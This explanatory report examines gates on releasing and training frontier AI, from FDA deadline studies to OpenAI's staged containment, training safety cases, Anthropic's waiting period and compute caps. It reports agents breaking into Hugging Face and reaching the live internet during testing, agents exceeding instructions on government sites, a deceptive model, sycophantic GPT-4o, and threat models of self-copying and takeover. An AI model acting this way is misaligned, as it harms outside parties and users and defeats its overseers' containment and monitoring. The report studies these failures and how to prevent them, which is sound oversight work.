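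In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Fourteen percent of the drugs approved near the deadline received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or were withdrawn from the market by the companies that sold them, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter later admitted that the team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

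The corrected rate is still three times as high for the drugs approved near the deadline, down from nearly five times. But the comparison is based on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few classification errors could change it noticeably. Approval near the deadline could also be a sign of a difficult case. A drug with worrying trial results may keep reviewers busy until the last week and also be more likely to harm patients, with or without a deadline.

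Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used data from a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suggest that these problems arise in the last stage of a review, when staff have too little time to settle a drug's warnings and plan how to manage its risks.

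In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and his co-authors Schick and Lanthier also challenge this study, arguing that it contained data errors and left out other obvious explanations. After correcting for both, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". The FDA had an interest in defending its decisions, and Carpenter's team had an interest in defending its finding, so neither side's affiliation shows who is right. The evidence that deadlines made drugs less safe is suggestive at best.

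The effect of deadlines on when people decide is less disputed. An FDA official who criticised the 2008 study said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues also give a convincing reason why deadlines could weaken a review. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, while the results of a poor decision may take years to appear, if they ever do. A company's reviewers face the same imbalance when a product team is waiting to launch.

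The 2008 study recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. If a company does set a deadline, and changes go live automatically when it passes, the review is only advisory. It would be safer to require that, by the deadline, reviewers approve the change, refuse it or state what evidence is missing, and to keep the change blocked unless they approve it. If reviewers regularly ask for more time, the company should check whether more changes are arriving than they can handle before it blames them for being slow.

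## Gates before internal use and further training

Faster reviews don't help with harm that happens before a model comes up for review. By the time a developer decides whether to launch a frontier model, staff may have worked with the model for months, and the company's automated systems may already run on it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on its developer's servers. Somebody could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Crash-testing cars before release is early enough because the main risk is to the people who use them. METR thinks powerful AI is more like research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long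 before anyone uses the results.

These risks call for gates at different points. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But once a model exists, thieves can take its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) even if nobody is running it, so protection against theft has to be in place before training starts. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to keep testing before public release.

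In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Developers run such evaluations partly to gather evidence for release decisions, but this one harmed another company before any release. A dangerous test therefore needs its own gate. Before it starts, someone should check what the model could reach if the test environment failed, who is watching, and how quickly they could stop it. The office assistant poses the same problem on a smaller scale. In a test with forged invoices, it could pay out real money if someone had connected it to the real bank by mistake.

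Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even if each step seems fine. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

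OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. This is encouraging, but OpenAI used known failures both to build and to test the safeguards, so the replay is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

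### Gates at three stages

In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development as well as for release, but only at "Critical", the top level of its scale. Those safeguards applied whether or not OpenAI planned to deploy the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a broader three-stage arrangement in which a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The table is based on EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

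| Stage | What the model can reach | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computing environments, with no live internet | Monitors track everything the model does, and teams of models try to break out of the environments |
| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors notice unsafe actions |
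| Public release | Outside users and their tools | Before this stage, OpenAI runs further safety tests and examines alerts from internal use; outside parties also test its most capable models |

Each stage produces evidence for the next. Alerts from employee use are especially valuable because they come from real work, which a model is less likely to classify as a test. But employees are the first people a bad model can harm, and their accounts may give it access to company systems. The second gate therefore has to be demanding even though no customer is involved.

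If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If the stop system becomes unavailable, output from frontier research models stops too. This is good design, because a failure of the stop system interrupts research instead of leaving a model running without a working stop system.

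At 2,000 actions an hour, the office assistant could take about 19 more actions in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start when the instruction is given, and a person or a monitor may take much longer to notice that something is wrong.

OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It did not claim that its improved environments were impossible to breach.

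### Two training pauses

OpenAI had stopped training twice before it published this arrangement. On August 18, it announced the first pause, which covered its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability.

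The second pause followed a failure on September 20, when an agent in training reached the live internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitors did detect the breach, according to EconoTimes.

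OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the fix and retested the system.

EconoTimes reports that the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to pause to September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Both dates could be correct if OpenAI stopped one run on September 20 and the others about five days later. In that case, the other runs may have continued for several days after OpenAI knew that an assumption in its safety case was false.

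A better rule would stop every training run that depends on an assumption as soon as someone shows that assumption is false. The office assistant's expiry dates for evidence follow the same idea. A company could apply the rule within minutes if it kept a list of which runs rely on which network controls.

OpenAI imposed both pauses on itself and said it expected to "hit pause" again. The September pause seems to have worked as a gate should, because training resumed after specified checks rather than on a preset date.

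### Safety cases for training

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether training should continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like these to become full safety cases, but admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

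A detailed account comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The process would work roughly like this:

1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
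3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training pauses automatically.
5. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, the company follows a prepared plan to pause all the runs it affects.

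On paper, this is a stronger gate than the one OpenAI uses for public release, where the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. Suppose each of three leaders has a 40% chance of recognising and refusing an unsafe run, independently of the others. If one refusal is enough, they stop it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If they need a majority, they stop it 35% of the time. But individual vetoes would also block more safe runs, about 14% if each leader would wrongly refuse a safe run 5% of the time.

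The real advantage is probably smaller, because all three leaders read the same documents and work for the same company. The dissenting report helps with the reliance on the same documents. Because the leaders share an employer, the guidelines would also give auditors enough access to check the safety case and let internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, read it. They would also hold leaders accountable in their performance reviews for the safety cases of their runs. That could offset some of the pressure to finish on time, provided that leaders get credit for delaying a run for a good reason.

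IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds a requirement that developers be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers. This matters particularly for internal use because, although a company can switch off a faulty model in seconds, the model's work may already be part of its successor.

OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them and expected to revise them.

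### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei first made the case for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that it can be built safely.

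Anthropic announced several measures with that second essay, and some press reports conflate them. It paused public releases of models it had already developed. Separately, it delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, this delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic also adopted a *waiting period*, a minimum time between finishing a model and using it for a given purpose. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment. The wording allows staff to use the new model for other work, including safety research, from the first day.

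Amodei proposes that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

A simple ban on using AI to build AI would not work well, because companies have used AI for years on mundane parts of the job, such as writing code to filter data. With a waiting period, nobody has to sort every task into acceptable and unacceptable kinds. But somebody still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and, as with a release gate, would have to consider the combined effect of small improvements.

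A wait also slows research by less than its own length, because researchers keep using the previous model. A simple formula shows why:

*days of progress lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)*

If the new model would make research 30% faster, a 60-day wait loses about 14 days of progress, because researchers with the new model could have done the same work in 46 days. If it would double their speed, the wait loses 30 days. A 14-day wait loses about 3 days in the first case and 7 in the second. These losses repeat with each new model, and they grow as AI does more of the research.

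### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has estimated the effect with a much more detailed model. Lifland reports the group's results for two milestones, the point when AI fully automates AI research and the point when it can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone.

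| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Those for the shorter wait assume that it stays in place the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm them, because both sets of estimates depend on the same group's modelling.

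Delaying one training run has much less effect. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company will probably have better methods when training begins.

Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting periods would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day trial, comparing it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h. Even over six more generations of models, Häggström's illustrative number, the waits would total only 84 days.

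Besides slowing progress, a waiting period can provide time for testing. Fourteen days would allow much more testing than the three that Apollo Research had with Astra, and 60 to 90 days would allow some of the slow, open-ended exploration that launch schedules tend to leave no time for. The rule has to require testing during the wait, because a developer could otherwise wait without testing the model and then use it to develop its successor. It would be safer to make the waiting period a minimum and to keep the model out of capability research until a reviewer has also approved the results.

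Lifland thinks even the 14-day trial is worthwhile, partly as practice. Anthropic would learn, for instance, which internal systems switch to the newest model automatically.

Outsiders would have trouble checking whether a company was observing the wait. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could break almost any such rule by using computers that nobody monitors. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the reports. Embedded evaluators could help, but only if they can see everywhere a company might run the model.

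### Limiting compute instead

The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. After the reallocation, capability research would get 19%, serving customers 51% and other research 11%.

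Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast AI progress, by about a year. That is considerably longer than the estimated delays from a waiting period, although the estimates use different milestones. They still think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

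Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on a system of safety cases, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy and must halt development if it can't. One objection is that this system ignores dangers that don't come from deploying a model. For example, thieves could steal a company's research methods and use them to build a dangerous model of their own.

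Westover also worries that such a system would act too late. Even if people know exactly where the danger begins, stopping may take longer than they expect.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would then carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

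OpenAI's experience in September gives this objection some support. Its safety case was wrong about whether a model could reach the internet, which is much easier to determine than whether a model has dangerous goals. But because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it was obvious which part of the case had failed and what OpenAI had to fix before it resumed.

Amodei prefers gates because they reward developers for better safeguards, but they do so only if reviewers can recognise good safeguards. Otherwise, gates mainly reward companies for writing persuasive safety cases.

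Compliance with a cap would also be hard to measure, because auditors would have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, and some safety work also improves them. A company near its limit would have a reason to label a project "safety", much as a product team has a reason to call its change minor. A cap also can't ensure that a particular experiment is safe. The July break-in happened during a test, and a company could run a badly contained test while staying well under its cap.

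*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine where extra compute for safety should come from. In the model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. When Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. An assumed 25% chance falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

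This suggests that extra safety research could provide most of the benefit even without a slowdown. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't show what a delay of many years would achieve. It also assumes that more compute for safety produces knowledge that reduces the danger. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement.

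For now, a cap and a gate together look more useful than either alone. The cap could slow development without anyone having to judge a particular model, while the gate would require adequate containment for each test, training run and internal deployment.

### Whether EU law covers internal testing

The companies' internal gates are mostly voluntary, and it is unclear how far the EU's AI Act applies to the same activities. The Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the kind of internal testing in which agents escaped, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports".

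The opposing argument is that the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from those models' development, a duty that would mean little if it began only at launch. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that its risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development, which fits either reading. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, a developer could owe European regulators a detailed account of a model's risks at launch, but nothing about a dangerous test it ran on the same model three months earlier.

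## How organisations let releases outrun their safeguards

Where the law is unclear, a release gate depends mostly on the organisation that runs it. Most of the organisations in the cases below had written rules, tests and people to review the results. Their gates still failed or nearly failed, and each case shows a different way this can happen.

### A launch date set before the evidence

Software projects tend to overrun, and testing comes near the end, so if the launch date is fixed, delays leave less time for tests. In the eight-week plan for the office assistant's payment feature, the team builds until the end of week 5 and tests in weeks 6 and 7. If building takes one week (20%) longer and the launch date doesn't move, the team has only one week left to test instead of two.

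GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from staff, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described the events anonymously.

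A member of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. Staff had expected the model to pass, and nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI released a model with dangerous capabilities. But the following year, testers complained that they had even less time to test o3.

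In April, OpenAI's preparedness team had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. It's a good plan because it makes the new version much easier to refuse, since the event can still go ahead. But it helps only if the tests find the problem in time, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

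Launch deadlines can also weaken the safeguards around testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on October 29. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to be quick to keep launches on schedule.

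On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Replaying a known attack is an easy test, but the result suggests that better monitoring in July could have given staff a day or more to step in.

A company can spot this problem in its own calendar. If the launch has a date but the tests don't, or the launch is the day after the last test, nobody will have time to act on a bad result. One remedy is to announce only a "no earlier than" date and postpone it by a day for every day the final version reaches testers late. But customers and sales staff tend to hear "no earlier than May 1" as "on May 1". When the date can't move, a tested fallback is the better protection.

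### Good numbers and a bad feeling

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The problem lasted several days:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout, and completed it the next day.
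- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and several were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' vague unease and decided to launch the update.

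The A/B test results were a poor guide because making the model too agreeable could improve them. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as one of its training signals. It thinks this probably made the model more agreeable, in combination with other changes that had each looked useful separately. The A/B tests also included these ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by a measure also used in training. A slower staged rollout with the same measurements might not have revealed the problem either.

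OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add a flattery test and, for some launches, an early trial with volunteers.

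This change may have mattered later. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was deceptive and went beyond what users had asked, which are both faults of behaviour. The 2025 promise didn't necessarily cause the cancellation, but under the earlier process such faults might only have gone into a progress report.

A company should worry when several testers' notes contain phrases like "seems odd" and nobody has the job of finding out why. It could let testers pause a launch for two or three days while somebody designs a proper test of their concern, but some of these pauses will be false alarms. Suppose each of ten testers has a 5% chance of objecting to a good model. If one objection is enough to pause a launch, the company will delay 40% of its good launches (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Requiring two objections lowers that to about 9%.

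Requiring two objections would still catch most real faults in this example. If each of the ten testers has a 30% chance of noticing a real fault, at least two will notice it 85% of the time. The calculation assumes that testers record their views before they talk to each other, and that someone on the team is able to recognise the fault. A company can arrange the first more easily than the second.

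### A release that goes around the gate

People who run a trial often don't think of it as a release, and a company's partners may not follow its procedures. Both problems appeared in India in 2022.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. According to Microsoft, the companies set up its processes in 2021 and defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo said that some colleagues believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

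A Microsoft spokesperson at first said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and the NZ Herald's version of the article still carries that statement. After publication, the same spokesperson said that "more research" had shown otherwise. Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

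There had been public signs of trouble before Bing's chatbot became notorious in February 2023, when it told Roose that it was in love with him and wanted to escape. That month, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the troubling chatbot months earlier.

Microsoft's mistaken denial shows how a company can bypass its own release gate and not know it when it keeps no record of which model each test used and who approved it. With such a record, the spokesperson could have checked in minutes.

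The deployment system described earlier, which checks for a signed approval before deploying a change, would stop most bypasses inside one company. For a partner, the developer could issue expiring access keys only for approved uses. Someone could also compare the models serving real users with the list of approvals every week. Neither measure works well once a partner has its own copy of the model, because the partner can then run it without asking. The developer then has to rely on its contract and on finding out when the partner breaks it.

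### An announcement that outruns the review

In another case from 2024, Microsoft publicly announced Recall on May 20. This Windows feature would take a screenshot every few seconds and let users search the images with AI. It was a main selling point of a new line of laptops due to go on sale on June 18. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff to put security ahead of new features.

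Security researchers soon got an early version of Recall working and found that it kept the text from its screenshots in a database that other software on the user's account could read. A thief who got malicious software onto the laptop could have copied months of the user's messages and bank details at once.

On June 7, Microsoft said that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to prove their identity to open it, and that the database would have stronger encryption. Six days later, it withdrew Recall from the launch. It released the revised version to volunteer testers in November and made it generally available in April 2025.

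The outcome was fairly good, because no customer received the original version of Recall on a new laptop. But the pressure to fix it came from outside Microsoft, after the company had told laptop makers, shareholders and customers to expect the feature. The weakness wasn't subtle, since it lay in how Recall stored its data, which reviewers can examine in a design document. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's reviewers missed the problem or raised it and were overruled.

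Announcing a feature makes every later finding harder to act on, because a three-month delay that would have been a change to an internal plan becomes a news story. A company could therefore treat the announcement as a release stage with its own small gate, at which a reviewer outside the team approves the design and every safety claim in the publicity. Reviewers should see the design before the marketing department finishes its video.

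This remedy conflicts with secrecy. Companies like to surprise their competitors, and may keep a major feature from most of their own staff until they announce it. A gate at this stage needs a few reviewers trusted with the company's secrets, who can't easily ask anyone else for advice.

### Reviewers without standing

A reviewer can report a problem on time and still have no effect. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in industry. The interviewees' most common problems were a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs and incentives that conflicted with their work, in organisations that acted only under outside pressure. Recommendations from a workshop on the findings included letting people at several levels of an organisation veto a project.

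*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on 25 interviews, four of them with machine learning staff who did not specialise in ethics. The ethics workers found product teams mostly friendly. "Everyone's like 'Oh, I want to do this,'" said one. But the ethics workers lacked authority and resources because senior leaders had not committed to the work. Frequent reorganisations made this worse, since people who depend on persuasion lose influence when the colleagues they have persuaded move to other teams. Those who spoke up took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

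Both samples are small, and neither can show how common these problems are. For the second study, the researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may leave out some of the most serious cases. It may also leave out people who were satisfied and had little to say. The study cites a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody implemented, but that figure could include auditors who had just one recommendation ignored in a long career.

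In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides agree, however, that senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

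Nobody appears to have lost a job. For a gate, it is important that someone still sees all the risks together and can object to a release because of them. OpenAI says that person is Jain, who announced two months later that GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the bar, so the new arrangement could evidently still stop a model. But it might now be easier to miss a danger that spans two subjects, such as a model using its hacking ability to get biological data.

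Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

The researchers disagree. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and says the only reason OpenAI gave was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Balesni was accused of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, but denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang was fired over access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety bodies, says Wang had been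 given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts. The House Democrats' letter mentions reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. They could have used that setting to hide a leak or for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

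The effect on the remaining staff depends only partly on who is right. A safety researcher who doesn't know which conversations with evaluators are allowed may stop having them, and the evaluators will learn less. The three researchers say this is already happening, though nobody has measured it. One of their fears did not come true, as METR was among the groups OpenAI named for its embedded assessments in November. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including one to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

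The obvious remedy is written rules of that kind, written reasons for dismissing a reviewer, and board review of the decision. But a company has real secrets to protect, and it could write rules strict enough to forbid most useful conversations. Even anonymous reporting, which OpenAI has offered since at least 2024, gives limited protection in a team of five, where everyone can guess who wrote the complaint.

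People's freedom to speak after they leave matters too. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree not to criticise the company. Those who didn't sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, with about $1.7 million at stake. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources about internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was solvable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

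OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Six days after the article, it disclosed its pause on new frontier model releases.

Two dozen sources can't show what most employees think, and people with worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. The models were also still unreleased, so the release gates had not yet let them through. The article is best read as an early warning. A board could check the warning with an anonymous survey asking everyone who helped test a model whether they would approve its release. If most would refuse and the executives plan to go ahead, the board should find out why before the launch.

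A veto would give reviewers more standing than a survey would, but reviewers whose careers depend on the product team may never use it. Making the veto easier to use and harder to ignore may help. For example, a reviewer could hold a release for a few days by writing one paragraph, and only a named executive could overrule the reviewer, also in writing.

### A complete form and unchanged work

Hospitals have tested something close to an impact assessment on a much larger scale than any AI company has. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist includes a pause before the first cut, when team members introduce themselves and confirm aloud the patient's identity and the planned operation.

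In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine of eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a surgical safety checklist. They compared about 3,700 patients from before the change with about 4,000 from afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements at the same hospitals could explain part of the fall.

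Ontario then adopted checklists across the province. In a 2014 paper in the same journal, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with a similar number after it. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance, and complications barely changed. Yet the hospitals had reported that their teams were using the checklist almost every time.

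The Ontario result rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the first study, but is compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth. The difference has several possible explanations. Ontario's hospitals started with a much lower death rate, so they had less to gain. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and researchers helped train their staff. Staff can also tick off a step, such as team introductions, before it has happened. Lucian Leape, a leading expert on patient safety, argued in an accompanying editorial that many Ontario teams were probably not really using the checklist.

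Impact assessments carry the same risk when an organisation makes them compulsory everywhere at once and then counts the forms. Warning signs include identical wording in the assessments of very different systems, and assessments completed in an afternoon after the software is finished. The most useful sign is whether the assessments changed anything. If the company with the office assistant completes 50 assessments and none leads to a new limit, a new test or a cancelled feature, the forms probably record decisions that people had already made.

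An organisation could test whether reviewers check impact assessments by planting errors in some of them. An auditor might submit an assessment that lists someone who left the company last year as responsible for monitoring the release, or that describes a stop switch that doesn't exist. If reviewers approve four out of five such assessments, a completed form is very little evidence that the safeguards it describes are in place.

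Planted errors take up reviewers' time and may cause resentment. They also test only whether people notice mistakes on paper. A hospital could find every faulty checklist and still have a team that won't speak up in front of a senior surgeon. Ontario's experience suggests spending more on training and less on proving that everyone complied, at least in the first year.

### Exceptions that become normal

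On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

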